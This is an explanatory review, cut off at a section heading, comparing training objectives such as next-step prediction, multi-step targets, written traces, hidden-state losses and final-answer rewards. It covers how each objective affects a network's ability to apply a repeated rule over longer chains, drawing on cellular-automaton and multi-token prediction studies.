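# Multi-Step Prediction, Step Labels and Hidden-State Objectives: Which Training Teaches a Model to Apply a Rule More Times Than It Practised

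## Five ways to train a model on a repeated rule, and what counts as a longer chain

Many problems consist of one rule applied repeatedly, with each step's result used as the next step's input. Examples include running a program, keeping a running total, and following a chain of facts from one person to another. A neural network can learn such a rule from examples, and it often does well on chains of the length it practised. Results on longer chains vary widely, partly because of the training objective, which is the target the network's output has to match and the penalty for missing it. Five objectives recur in the research: next-step prediction, multi-step prediction, imitation of labelled intermediate steps, prediction of the network's own next hidden state (the vector of activations it computes internally), and supervision of the final answer alone.

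A ring of five cells is enough to show how they differ. Each cell holds 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes a new value, the exclusive-or of its two neighbours: 1 if exactly one neighbour holds a 1, and 0 otherwise. From 00100 the ring goes through these states:

00100 → 01010 → 10001 → 11011

The first and last cells are neighbours, and at the third step the first cell stays at 1 only because the last cell holds a 1. The four states are x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The chain length K is the number of times the rule has to run in sequence to get from the question to the answer, so a question about x₃ given x₀ has K = 3.

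Systems like this are called cellular automata, and the closest comparison of the objectives uses them. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on rows of 20 cells where each new value depends on five cells. There are about 4.3 billion such rules. The network sees ten successive states and has to work out the rule before it can apply it. On the five-cell ring the rule never changes, so the network only has to learn to apply it repeatedly.

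### One trajectory, several targets

Here p(x₁ | x₀) is the probability that the network assigns to the output x₁ given the input x₀. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct output, and it grows as that probability shrinks. For now, we treat each five-cell state as a single output, but in practice each bit is a separate token, the unit of text that a transformer reads and writes.

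Next-step prediction has 00100 as input and 01010 as target:

loss = −log p(x₁ | x₀)

The same loss applies to the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃). A network trained this way has only practised K = 1. To get x₃, someone has to run it three times and feed each output back in.

Multi-step prediction asks for later states without supplying the ones between, and it comes in two forms. In the direct form the target is 11011 alone:

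loss = −log p(x₃ | x₀)

This is also final-answer supervision, since nothing but the end result enters the loss. In the parallel form the input is 00100 followed by three blank positions, and the network has to fill in 01010, 10001 and 11011 together. With □ for the blanks:

loss = −log p(x₁ | x₀, □) − log p(x₂ | x₀, □) − log p(x₃ | x₀, □)

The intermediate states act as step labels here, but the network never receives them as input. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a later study of cellular automata, stresses that in its version of the task, the network predicts all the states from mask tokens and reads none of its own predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call the same method "teacherless" training and replace the answer so far with a repeated special token. Other researchers add extra output heads to the network to get several predictions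 at once.

A network trained on the direct form can fit its examples without learning the rule, as the ring shows. After three applications of the rule, each cell of x₃ is the exclusive-or of the four *other* cells of x₀. This means that every cell flips if the starting state has an odd number of 1s, and no cell changes if it has an even number. A network could fit every K = 3 example perfectly with this formula, but the formula contains no step that could be repeated to answer K = 2 or K = 5.

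A written trace uses the same three targets as the parallel form, but the network outputs them one after another and reads each one before producing the next:

loss = −log p(x₁ | x₀) − log p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂)

Only the right-hand side of each bar has changed, but every term now needs just one application of the rule, because the model can read the previous state. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction on text that includes the intermediate steps. So the dispute over next-token prediction is often about which text the model trains on.

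A hidden-state objective adds a target that nobody writes down. Let h₀ be the hidden vector the network computes after reading x₀, and h₁ the vector after it has also read x₁. A small second network g takes h₀ and x₁ and outputs an estimate of h₁:

loss = −log p(x₁ | x₀) + λ · distance( g(h₀, x₁), h₁ )

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give the best-developed version. Because the network produces its own target, it could in principle lower the distance by making all its vectors alike. They guard against this with a stop-gradient, so training moves the estimate towards h₁ but does not move h₁ towards the estimate. They also run g forward several steps, penalise the error at each, and add a term that compares the token predictions made from the estimated vector with those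 made from the real one. After training, the transformer can generate without g. Because g receives the correct next state x₁ as an input, and the correct x₂ and x₃ as well during the longer runs, the extra term gives practice in updating an internal summary when a known state arrives, but not in getting from x₀ to x₃ unaided.

Final-answer supervision by reward works on whole attempts. The network generates an output y, with whatever intermediate text it likes, and receives a reward R(y) for the last state only:

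loss = −(average of R(y) over the network's own outputs)

In the simplest scheme, the reward R is 1 for a final state of 11011 and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Memorization* uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at one question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The paper's reward is the share of correct tokens in the final state, so 11010 would score 0.8. An attempt that wrote 01010, then 00000, then 11011 would get full reward despite the wrong intermediate states. Process supervision also grades each step, so it would catch those errors.

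### How many steps fit in one pass

A transformer is a stack of layers. During one pass, each layer runs once, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A layer can do a lot of work in parallel across the positions in the text, but a result that appears in layer 20 cannot return to layer 3 within the same pass. If one application of the ring's rule took two layers, an eight-layer network that worked step by step could apply the rule at most four times.

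Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They rewrite a network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and define the network's depth as the longest path through the shallowest such circuit of reasonable size. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and T tokens of text, the depth is at most on the order of L × (log T + log D). The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion parameters, they calculate a ceiling of 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations, so doubling the length of the text raises the ceiling by only 20. A chain whose length grows in proportion to the text will eventually exceed that ceiling, unless the rule has a shortcut.

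Shortcuts that use fewer layers than steps are common. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate T steps of any machine with finitely many states using a number of layers that grows only like log T. The network combines the steps before running them. One layer merges step 1 with step 2, step 3 with step 4 and so on, and the next layer merges the pairs, so eight steps need three rounds of merging. Some rules need even fewer layers. A single layer can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which is the quantity behind the formula for x₃ on the five-cell ring. So a network needs about one layer per step only if it iterates the rule. The paper's experiments matter more for the question of longer chains. They showed that transformers trained in the standard way did find shortcuts, but that these did badly on sequence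 lengths absent from training.

A written trace lifts the bound because each output token is fed back into the first layer. Layer 3 can therefore use a result from layer 20 on the next pass, and each written state adds another full pass. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that T written steps let a transformer of constant depth simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates.

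A looped network gains depth by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, so its hidden state after loop r+1 is h(r+1) = f(h(r)). *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes the effective depth as layers times loops, so four layers looped eight times give a depth of 32. Since every loop uses the same weights, the network can run more loops at test time than in training. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) calls written traces "horizontal" reasoning and looping "vertical", and notes that a trace takes up more memory with every token while extra loops do not. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs networks that simulate a given Turing machine and can trade written steps for loops. This suggests that traces and loops may be more similar than they look, though the result covers only that construction.

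All of this concerns what a network could compute with the right weights. Training may not find those weights, so measured performance can fall far below that limit. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for the sum over several words. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of that year, could not handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. With written reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 handled over 100. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition parallelises well, so a depth limit alone does not explain the failure at seven words.

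### Teacher forcing and compounding error

In the loss for the written trace, the x₁ and x₂ to the right of the bars are the correct states from the training data. This is called teacher forcing. The network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, even if it would have written different ones itself. At test time, it predicts from its own earlier output instead. Suppose it writes 01011 as the first state when the correct one is 01010. If it then applies the rule correctly twice, it gets 00011 and then 10111. The final answer is wrong because of one wrong bit in the first step.

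If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no mistake ever gets repaired, then the whole chain succeeds with probability p to the power K. For K = 100:

- at p = 0.99 the chain succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366);
- at p = 0.999 it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the length at which success drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). With s set at one half, an accuracy of 0.99 per step gives a length of 69 steps, and 0.999 gives 693, so small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in length. The choice of score also matters, because errors compound across bits as well as steps. If p = 0.99 is the accuracy per *bit*, and bits fail independently, a whole five-cell state comes out right 95% of the time, and a chain of 100 states comes out right less than 1% of the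 time. Similar networks can therefore look very different depending on whether a paper reports the share of correct bits or exact match, which requires every position to be right.

Neither assumption behind the formula is reliable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the argument to work on teacher forcing in 2015 and to Yann LeCun's criticism of language models in 2023. It objects that errors are not spread evenly, because only a small share of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. That objection is much weaker for a chain like the ring's, where every state depends on the one before.

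Experiments by Sinha and colleagues point to a worse problem, in which a model's errors make further errors more likely. The researchers had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose, and larger models were also affected. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every answer in the history was wrong.

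*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that models executing a stated arithmetic procedure almost never recover after a wrong first answer. Averaged across models, accuracy differed by about 43% between 5-step and 95-step procedures.

Models can still carry out long chains exactly. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a message into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from call to call. On one provider's servers, it got the exact code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one (62%), which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call. The 62% is a generous estimate because another 71 runs produced no code, though some of those were aborted during development. The success rate collapsed when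 the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that the formula assumes teacher forcing has produced an accurate one-step predictor, and describes only what happens when that predictor runs on its own output. On some tasks, training fails to produce one, because the model can easily predict later tokens from the correct prefix without learning the skill the task requires. Checking and backtracking at test time can help with compounding error, but cannot recover a skill the model never learned.

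### Three meanings of "longer"

Papers use phrases like "deeper generalisation" for results of quite different strength. The weakest result is success on new starting states at a chain length already used in training, such as when a network trains on K = 3 and is tested on K = 3. *Beyond Memorization* shows that this can be hard, but success doesn't show whether the network can handle K = 4. In its basic comparison, that study trains a separate model for each number of steps ahead, from one to four.

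Extending to untrained lengths is a separate problem, in which a model trains on chains up to some length K and is tested on longer ones. Kohli and colleagues call this depth extrapolation, and give the example of training on chains of up to five facts and testing on chains of ten.

Another ability is applying unseen rules. On the ring, this would mean replacing exclusive-or with some other function of the two neighbours and showing the network a few states from which to infer it. *Beyond Memorization* uses separate rules for training and testing, so it gives good evidence of this ability, but only at trained lengths. Kohli and colleagues test a related ability they call systematic generalisation, which is combining facts that the model has learned individually but never seen in a chain. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise tests longer formulas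 separately from formulas with unfamiliar combinations of symbols. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

Even a test at untrained lengths can mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) separates longer text from more reasoning steps. Nine cells with K = 3 make a longer text, and five cells with K = 9 make a longer chain. Written traces mix the two, since every extra step adds tokens, and the trace eventually reaches positions that did not occur in training. A failure may then come from the positions and have little to do with the rule. A network can also succeed without applying the rule K times. On the five-cell ring, four applications of the rule always give the same state as one, so the states repeat every three steps and the answer for K = 100 is x₁. A network that had learned this cycle would appear to extrapolate perfectly. Pai and Xian chose MD5 partly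 because it has no such structure to exploit.

Their result, like that of Sinha and colleagues, also does not establish how long the chains in the models' training data were. A run of 196 steps is long, but it may not be longer than those the model practised. The experiments that follow therefore count as evidence for an objective only to the extent that they show correct answers at values of K larger than any in training, on a task where the model cannot skip the extra steps.

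## Cellular automata: the closest direct comparison of the objectives

The widest comparison of training objectives on one task uses cellular automata. Burtsev designed the task in 2024 and tried four training targets. In 2025, *Beyond Memorization* rebuilt his dataset and added written traces, reinforcement learning and several ways of giving a network more computation. It concluded that training on multi-step prediction plays a central role, and that explicit intermediate states are the most reliable route to deeper reasoning. The results do favour explicit intermediate states, but nearly all come from chain lengths that the networks had practised, so they are weak evidence about longer chains.

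### The data and the tasks

A cell's new value depends on its own current value and those of the two cells on each side. These five bits can form 32 patterns, so a rule is a table with 32 entries. For each sample, Burtsev drew a random table and a random starting row of 20 cells, then ran the rule to get 20 successive rows. The network receives the first ten. He used 950,000 samples for training and 100,000 for testing, and no test rule appears in the training set.

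Ten rows usually contain enough information to work out the rule. If all 32 patterns were equally common, seeing every one would take about 129 cell updates on average, or six to seven rows. Accuracy in Burtsev's tests stopped improving after eight rows. But real trajectories are less varied. An example in *Beyond Memorization* soon alternates between two rows that together contain only ten of the 32 patterns. On a trajectory like this, a network can answer K = 2 and K = 4 by copying the last row it received, without applying any rule.

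Burtsev's four tasks all start from the same ten rows:

- predict one later row, without the rows in between;
- predict the next four rows in parallel, from blank positions;
- predict one later row and the 32 bits of the rule;
- predict one later row, with the rule supplied as an extra input.

Comparing the two studies takes care because they count steps differently. Burtsev's k is the number of rows skipped, so his k = 1 is K = 2 here. In *Beyond Memorization*, k = 1 is the next row, so k and K agree. Burtsev used a four-layer transformer with vectors of width 512, in which every position can read every other. The main network in *Beyond Memorization* also has four layers, but its vectors have width 128, and each position can read only earlier ones, as in most language models. Burtsev reports the share of correct bits, while *Beyond Memorization* reports the share of rows with every bit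 correct.

| Study and score | Training target | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burtsev, share of bits | one later row | 0.96 | 0.80 | below 0.75 | below 0.75 |
| | next four rows in parallel | – | 0.95 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
| | one later row and the rule | – | 0.91 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| | one later row, rule supplied | near 1 | near 1 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
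| *Beyond Memorization*, exact match | one later row | 0.95 | 0.40 | below 0.25 | below 0.25 |
| | written trace | above 0.90 | above 0.90 | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |

Bit accuracy and exact match can't be reliably converted into each other. Guessing at random gets half the bits right, so a bit accuracy of 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and perfection. A network could reach 0.75 by getting about five bits wrong in every row, and almost no row would then be fully correct. It could also reach 0.75 by getting half the rows fully correct and guessing the rest, which would give an exact match of about 0.50.

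### What Burtsev found in 2024

Training the model to predict the next four rows in parallel raised accuracy at K = 2 from 0.80 to 0.95 but made little difference at K = 3 and K = 4. This target and the one that includes the rule both improved prediction of the very next row.

Burtsev considered two explanations for the drop beyond K = 2. The network might have nowhere to store the intermediate rows, or it might have too few layers to compute them. The parallel target gives each intermediate row its own positions, which makes a lack of storage unlikely, so he varied the number of layers. With the parallel target, the network needed two layers to predict the next row accurately, four for two rows ahead, seven for three and ten for four. An increase of two or three layers per step is what one would expect if the network applies the rule one step at a time rather than using a shortcut.

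He also fed each predicted row back into the networks as input until they had extended the ten given rows to twenty. The network that received the rule did best, followed closely by those trained on parallel rows and on the rule. The network trained on a single row did clearly worse. At two, three and four steps ahead, all four networks did better when they generated row by row than when they predicted the later row directly.

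These rollouts are the closest either study comes to testing longer chains. The single-row network was trained on one step and the parallel network on four, and both then ran for ten. However, a loop outside the network repeated the steps, and each pass had to get only one row right. Burtsev also scored the rollouts by bits, so the scores do not show how many trajectories stayed correct to the end.

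### What more computation added in 2025

*Beyond Memorization* confirmed the steep drop. Its four-layer transformer predicted the next row exactly in 95% of cases, but accuracy fell to 40% at K = 2 and below 25% at K = 3 and K = 4. Widening the vectors barely helped. Adding layers raised accuracy at K = 1 and K = 2 up to four to six layers, and at K = 3 up to about twelve. At K = 4, accuracy stayed poor even with sixteen layers, whereas Burtsev had reported success with ten. The different metrics may explain part of this gap, since a row with two wrong bits scores 0.90 under his metric and zero under exact match. The training targets also differed, as Burtsev's ten-layer network had labels for every intermediate row and the sixteen-layer network had a label for the last row only.

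However, the labels alone did not help the smaller network. The 2025 researchers trained their four-layer transformer to predict several rows in parallel. Training became unstable, so they started the network for each K from the one they had trained for K − 1. Accuracy hardly changed, even though they reported the checkpoint with the best total score over K = 2 to K = 4, which should have favoured this method.

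The parallel labels became useful when the network could also compute for longer. Adaptive computation time (ACT), which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, lets a network repeat a layer a variable number of times at each position. After each repetition, a small added unit outputs a halting weight between 0 and 1:

p(t) = σ(W · h(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state before repetition t, W and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The layer stops repeating once the weights add up to about 1. If the first three weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total passes 1 at the third repetition. The third weight then shrinks to 0.2 so that the total is exactly 1, and the output is 0.3 · h(1) + 0.5 · h(2) + 0.2 · h(3). The training loss includes a small penalty on the last weight to discourage unnecessary repetition.

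When the target was a single later row, ACT improved the transformer at K = 2 but not at K = 3 or K = 4. The researchers describe this as adding about one effective step. Combining ACT with parallel targets worked better than using either alone, and gave the best results of any method without a written trace. This suggests that labels for intermediate rows help only if the network has enough computation to produce those rows.

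It is less clear that the computation needs to be adaptive. The researchers tried a version that always repeats each layer three times, about the most that the ACT networks used. With one later row as the target, this fixed version improved the transformer at K = 2 and K = 3, so the extra computation seems to matter more than deciding when to stop. With parallel targets, ACT did better than the fixed version. Three repetitions of four layers make twelve layer applications, more than the ten layers Burtsev's network needed for K = 4, so having enough depth evidently does not guarantee that a network will learn to use it.

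Recurrence between parts of the input gave a similar gain. A memory-augmented transformer, which reads the rows two at a time and passes a memory from each pair to the next, reached K = 2 without ACT, but not K = 3. Two other recurrent designs, an LSTM and Mamba, failed at K = 2 and beyond, with or without ACT.

The designs ranked differently on a second task, in which the network reads a sequence of elements from a mathematical group and outputs the running product at each position. The researchers recorded how many layers each design needed to reach 70% exact match on sequences of 5 to 40 elements. The transformer and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, while the LSTM needed only one and the memory-augmented transformer one or two. A recurrent network can update the running product each time it reads an element. It cannot work this way on the cellular automaton task, because its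 input does not include the future rows it has to compute.

### Written traces and reinforcement learning

A written trace puts those rows into the input. The four-layer transformer trained to write every intermediate row and read it back kept exact match above 90% for all four values of K. The same design scored below 25% at K = 4 when it had to answer directly.

This is also better than the result expected from applying the next-row network four times. A network that gets each row right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four rows right about 81% of the time. To exceed 90%, it would need to get each row right about 97.4% of the time. One possible reason for the better result is that a four-row trace supplies four rows of targets per sample instead of one.

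Intermediate labels may have to be close together to be worth adding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares networks that predict an automaton's final state directly with networks that also predict evenly spaced states along the way. If the final state is 16 steps away and there are two targets, they lie at steps 8 and 16, so each prediction still has to cover eight applications of the rule. The comparison counts the computation and information that each network's intermediate states require. On that measure, a few intermediate states did not help. According to the paper, each prediction remained nearly as hard as before, while the extra states added to the computation and information required.

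Reinforcement learning had partial success without labels for the intermediate rows. The researchers took a transformer that could already predict the next row, let it write freely before answering, and rewarded it only for getting the final row right. It succeeded at K = 3, where the paper reports performance comparable to that of the written traces. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same starting network on the final row failed.

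The network had already learned from correctly labelled examples how to apply the rule once, so reinforcement learning only had to teach it to apply the rule several times and write down the results. The experiment does not show whether a reward for the final row could have taught the rule from scratch.

### Does it help to predict the rule?

The two studies disagree on whether training a model to predict the rule helps. Burtsev found that adding the rule to the training target raised accuracy at K = 3 and K = 4 to about 0.85, from about 0.75 with parallel rows. He argued that learning to represent the rule is harder at first but carries over better to distant rows. *Beyond Memorization* reports no such benefit, even though most of its networks recovered the rule's bits well.

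Both findings could be correct because they use different scores. If errors were independent, a per-bit accuracy of 0.75 would make about 0.3% of rows fully correct, and 0.85 would make about 4%. A large improvement in Burtsev's results could therefore almost disappear under exact match. Errors in these networks are probably not independent, so this can only be a partial explanation. The difference in width, or in which positions can read each other, may also matter.

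Another result casts doubt on whether knowing the rule caused the improvement Burtsev found. His network that received the complete rule as input scored only about 0.75 at K = 3 and K = 4, lower than the network that had to infer it. If knowing the rule helped, the network that received it should have done at least as well. The extra target may have helped in another way, for instance by shaping what the early layers learned.

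The rule is also an imperfect target. *Beyond Memorization* points out that many trajectories never show all 32 patterns, so the network cannot infer the rule's entries for the missing patterns from the input. Training still penalises it for getting those entries wrong.

In both studies, supplying the rule makes next-row prediction nearly perfect, but accuracy still falls sharply by K = 3, and in the later study it has already fallen at K = 2. So the networks' main difficulty was applying the rule repeatedly within one pass, and better rule inference would not have removed it.

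### Which chain lengths the networks had practised

With the single-row target, the 2025 study trained a separate network for each K. The 40% at K = 2 and the poor result at K = 4 therefore come from networks trained on the length they were tested on, so they measure how hard each length is to learn. The parallel networks followed the gradual schedule described above, so they too practised each length before the test.

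One experiment in the appendix uses a single network for several lengths. A special token after the ten rows sets whether the network must predict one, two, three or four steps ahead. At K = 2, the plain transformer scored 32% and the memory-augmented one 43%. ACT raised accuracy at K = 2 to as much as 85%, but at K = 4 every version scored about a quarter or less. The experiment shows that one network can adjust its computation to the number of steps requested, to a limited extent. Training included all four lengths and the network was not tested at K = 5, so the experiment does not show whether it can predict further ahead than it practised.

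The reinforcement learning result has the same limitation, although a figure caption describes it as extrapolating to three steps. The researchers set out to train the network on multi-step questions using only the final row, and they describe no test in which K = 3 was left out of that training.

The written traces also stop at K = 4, which the paper describes as saturating its benchmark. The dataset holds ten further rows for every trajectory, so it would have been easy to test every length up to K = 10. If errors were independent and the accuracy per row stayed the same, a network with 90% exact match at K = 4 would get about 77% at K = 10, but it might do much worse once the trace reached positions the network was not trained on. The comparison shows that written traces make chains of two to four steps much easier to learn, but it does not show whether they generalise to longer chains.

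### Exact rollouts from next-step training

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how far next-step prediction can go when the network generates one state at a time. The first, *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026), used an 8 × 8 grid. A cell's next value depends on its own value and on how many of its eight neighbours are 1, which allows 262,144 rules, half used for training and half for testing. Each network received eight frames and had to produce the next eight, and a rollout counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

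A standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole grid, got 96.3% of cells right on unseen rules but only 18.9% of rollouts by this strict score. If errors were independent, a network that got 99.9% of cells right would still get about two rollouts in five wrong. Guo and Liu name Burtsev's study among those whose scores don't show this problem. They also removed trajectories in which the network would need a part of the rule that the eight frames never show. Without that filter, the network could not have inferred the answer for about a third of their trajectories.

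The models failed on unseen rules because they did not reliably connect each local situation in one frame with its outcome in the next, not because they had to apply a rule repeatedly. On a single known rule, Conway's Game of Life, the same convolutional network and the standard transformers completed every eight-frame rollout. Guo and Liu changed the input so that each cell's token also included the cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame. With this change and the same next-frame objective, a two-layer transformer completed 99.9% of rollouts on unseen rules, up from 25.8%. A convolutional network with filters that span two adjacent frames reached 99.7%.

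Guo and Liu also compared predicting frames together with predicting them in order. Their diffusion model starts with noise in all eight future frames and gradually cleans them up. The standard version cleans all the frames jointly, and it completed no rollouts on unseen rules. An improved version that also worked jointly completed 4.5%. When they made the improved network finish each frame before starting the next, without retraining it, the figure rose to 27.9%. When they also trained it in that order, it reached 99.4%. Later frames depend on earlier ones, which in joint prediction can keep changing until the end. *Beyond Memorization* found a similar advantage for written traces over parallel targets, in a different kind of network.

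The second study, *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trained two-layer transformers on next-token prediction, using 50 million trajectories for each setting. On unseen deterministic rules, the networks got at least 99.99% of cells right while generating from their own output. Tests on the attention patterns support an explanation for why two layers are enough. The first layer gathers the values of the neighbouring cells, and the second finds earlier places where the same pattern occurred and copies what came next. This fits Burtsev's finding that accurate next-row prediction begins at two layers. If each further step requires another round of gathering and matching, that would help explain why his models needed two or three more layers per step.

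These rollouts count as longer chains in one sense. A convolutional network that has learned to predict one frame and then generates eight correct ones has gone from K = 1 to K = 8, with an external loop doing the repeating. The case is weaker for the transformers, which were not tested on sequences longer than those they trained on. Guo and Liu's transformers trained on sequences of sixteen frames, the same total length as in the test. Kazemian and colleagues tested rollouts of four or six steps within trajectories of the training length, and for a figure showing a 52-step rollout they trained a separate network on trajectories of that full length. Their transformers learn a separate vector for every position in the input, so a network trained on 12 steps has no trained vectors for the thirteenth.

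### Language models on the same kind of task

*Beyond Memorization* also tested language models from 2025 on a version of the task. Seven friends sit around a table, and in each round every friend raises a hand or doesn't, according to a hidden rule based on what they and their two neighbours did in the previous round. The model reads a description of five rounds and predicts a later one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score was about 0.72 at K = 1 and 0.69 at K = 4. Llama 3.3 70B and the Nemotron models scored close to what they would have got by repeating the last round. In a harder game with 20 friends, a five-person rule and ten rounds, no model reached 10%.

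The scores understate the models' accuracy because a smaller language model extracted the final answers from their responses, and it did so correctly only about 80% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would therefore have scored around 0.80. Correcting for this puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at roughly 0.90. Its accuracy barely fell between K = 1 and K = 4, unlike that of the small networks that had to answer in one pass.

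*CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025), a later test, used automata whose cells can take up to six values. Each model saw five input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a sixth input, with each output one to three steps after its input. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 62.3% of cells right on 100 ordinary tasks and 48.1% on 100 harder ones. A transformer with 10 million parameters, trained on about 95,000 such tasks, got 58.0% and 32.4% on the full test sets. The five examples are guaranteed to cover only half of the patterns in the question, so some answers depend partly on guessing. The overall scores also combine one, two and three steps, so the effect of chain length cannot be determined from them. Newer models have since replaced those used in both tests, so the results are not a guide to current abilities.

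### Later states as the only evidence for a rule

Besides affecting how well a network applies a rule, multi-step targets can teach it parts of the rule that next-step training leaves out. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on one fixed rule at a time and hid some entries in the rule's table. The loss ignored the network's output wherever a hidden pattern occurred, at any step. The network could therefore learn a hidden entry only from the mistakes that a wrong value would cause in other cells at later steps.

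On the five-cell ring, suppose training never scores the case where the left neighbour is 0 and the right neighbour is 1. The correct output is 1, but the network outputs 0. Starting from 00100, it produces 00010, then 00001, then 10000, while the correct states are 01010, 10001 and 11011. In the first two steps, the loss excludes every wrong cell. At the third step, the network outputs 0 for the second cell, which should be 1. The loss counts this error because the cell's left neighbour is 1 and its right neighbour is 0 in the correct second state. From this starting state, only training that runs the network for at least three steps would penalise the mistake.

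Gray trained over four steps and compared three methods. In "soft" unrolling, the network's probabilities at one step become its input for the next, so a correction at step 3 can flow back through steps 2 and 1. "Hard" unrolling rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1 first and passes back an approximate correction. The last method trains on a single step. On a five-cell rule with eight of its 32 entries hidden, accuracy on the hidden entries was:

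- 96.7% with soft unrolling;
- 65.5% with hard unrolling;
- 63.1% with single-step training.

Always guessing the most common output among the hidden entries would score 62.5%, so single-step training taught the network almost nothing about them. Hard unrolling did little better on this rule, succeeding in one of ten runs. On another rule it sometimes recovered hidden entries completely, so soft unrolling is not necessary, though it makes success much more likely.

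Gray also ruled out the possibility that the network was inferring the hidden entry from similar patterns. He used the exclusive-or of three cells, a rule in which changing any one bit reverses the output. Every pattern that differs from the hidden one in a single bit therefore has the opposite answer, and Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get it wrong. The transformer at first recovered the hidden entry in only 8 of 80 runs. For the six entries it had never recovered, longer training brought success in 47 of 60 runs. Accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones reached about 85%, then rose quickly. Before that point, the network's other errors probably mask the effects of one wrong entry.

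The five-cell rule was recoverable in every run with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, but in none with 16 hidden.

This is good evidence that a multi-step loss can provide information that a one-step loss cannot. The network still predicts one step at a time and feeds its output back, so the result does not directly apply to networks that predict several states in parallel. The result also does not concern longer chains. Gray accepts earlier findings that transformers fail on sequences longer than those in training, and treats that failure as a separate problem from learning a missing part of a rule.

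His second experiment also supports intermediate steps in the same limited sense. A transformer read a few integers, worked out which two operations connected them, and applied those operations to a new number. One of the 49 pairs of operations never appeared in training. When the transformer wrote out the intermediate values, it solved 73.2% of problems with the missing pair "exclusive-or, then or". When it named only the operations, it solved 29.1%. Three other missing pairs showed the same pattern, but every chain in training and testing was exactly two operations long.

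## Predicting several tokens ahead in arithmetic and path-finding

Training a network to fill in several later rows of a cellular automaton at once helped mainly when the network could also compute for longer. Language models mostly use a different form of multi-step prediction, which keeps the ordinary text as input and adds predictions of later tokens at every position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) described the version that later studies build on in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, and tested it on arithmetic problems longer than any in training. Later work on finding paths through graphs explains more clearly why predicting several tokens ahead helps, but rarely tests paths longer than those in training.

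### One trunk and several heads

Most of the network is a shared stack of layers, the trunk, which reads the text so far and produces a hidden vector. Several output heads, each one transformer layer, take that vector as input. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. Suppose the training text is A B C D E and the network has three heads. Once it has read A B, the loss is:

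loss = −log p₁(C | A B) − log p₂(D | A B) − log p₃(E | A B)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities from the three heads. Training sums this loss over every position in the text. The network still receives the correct text as input, as in ordinary teacher forcing, but the second head has to predict D without C as input. All three terms adjust the trunk, so it has to carry information about later tokens as well as the next one.

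At test time, the network generates one token at a time with the first head and drops the others, so any gain in accuracy has to come from what the trunk learned. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one layer from the trunk for every head they added. The network can instead keep the extra heads at test time to draft tokens in advance, which made generation up to three times faster.

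They speculate that the summed loss puts more weight on decisions that shape what follows. In the sequence 1 2 3 4 5 A B C, every step is easy to predict except the jump from 5 to A. With three heads, six terms of the loss depend on that jump: A predicted from 3, 4 and 5, B predicted from 4 and 5, and C predicted from 5. An easy step accounts for three terms. In general, with n heads, a hard choice accounts for n(n+1)/2 terms and an ordinary step for n, while in next-token prediction every step accounts for one.

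### Polynomials with more operations than in training

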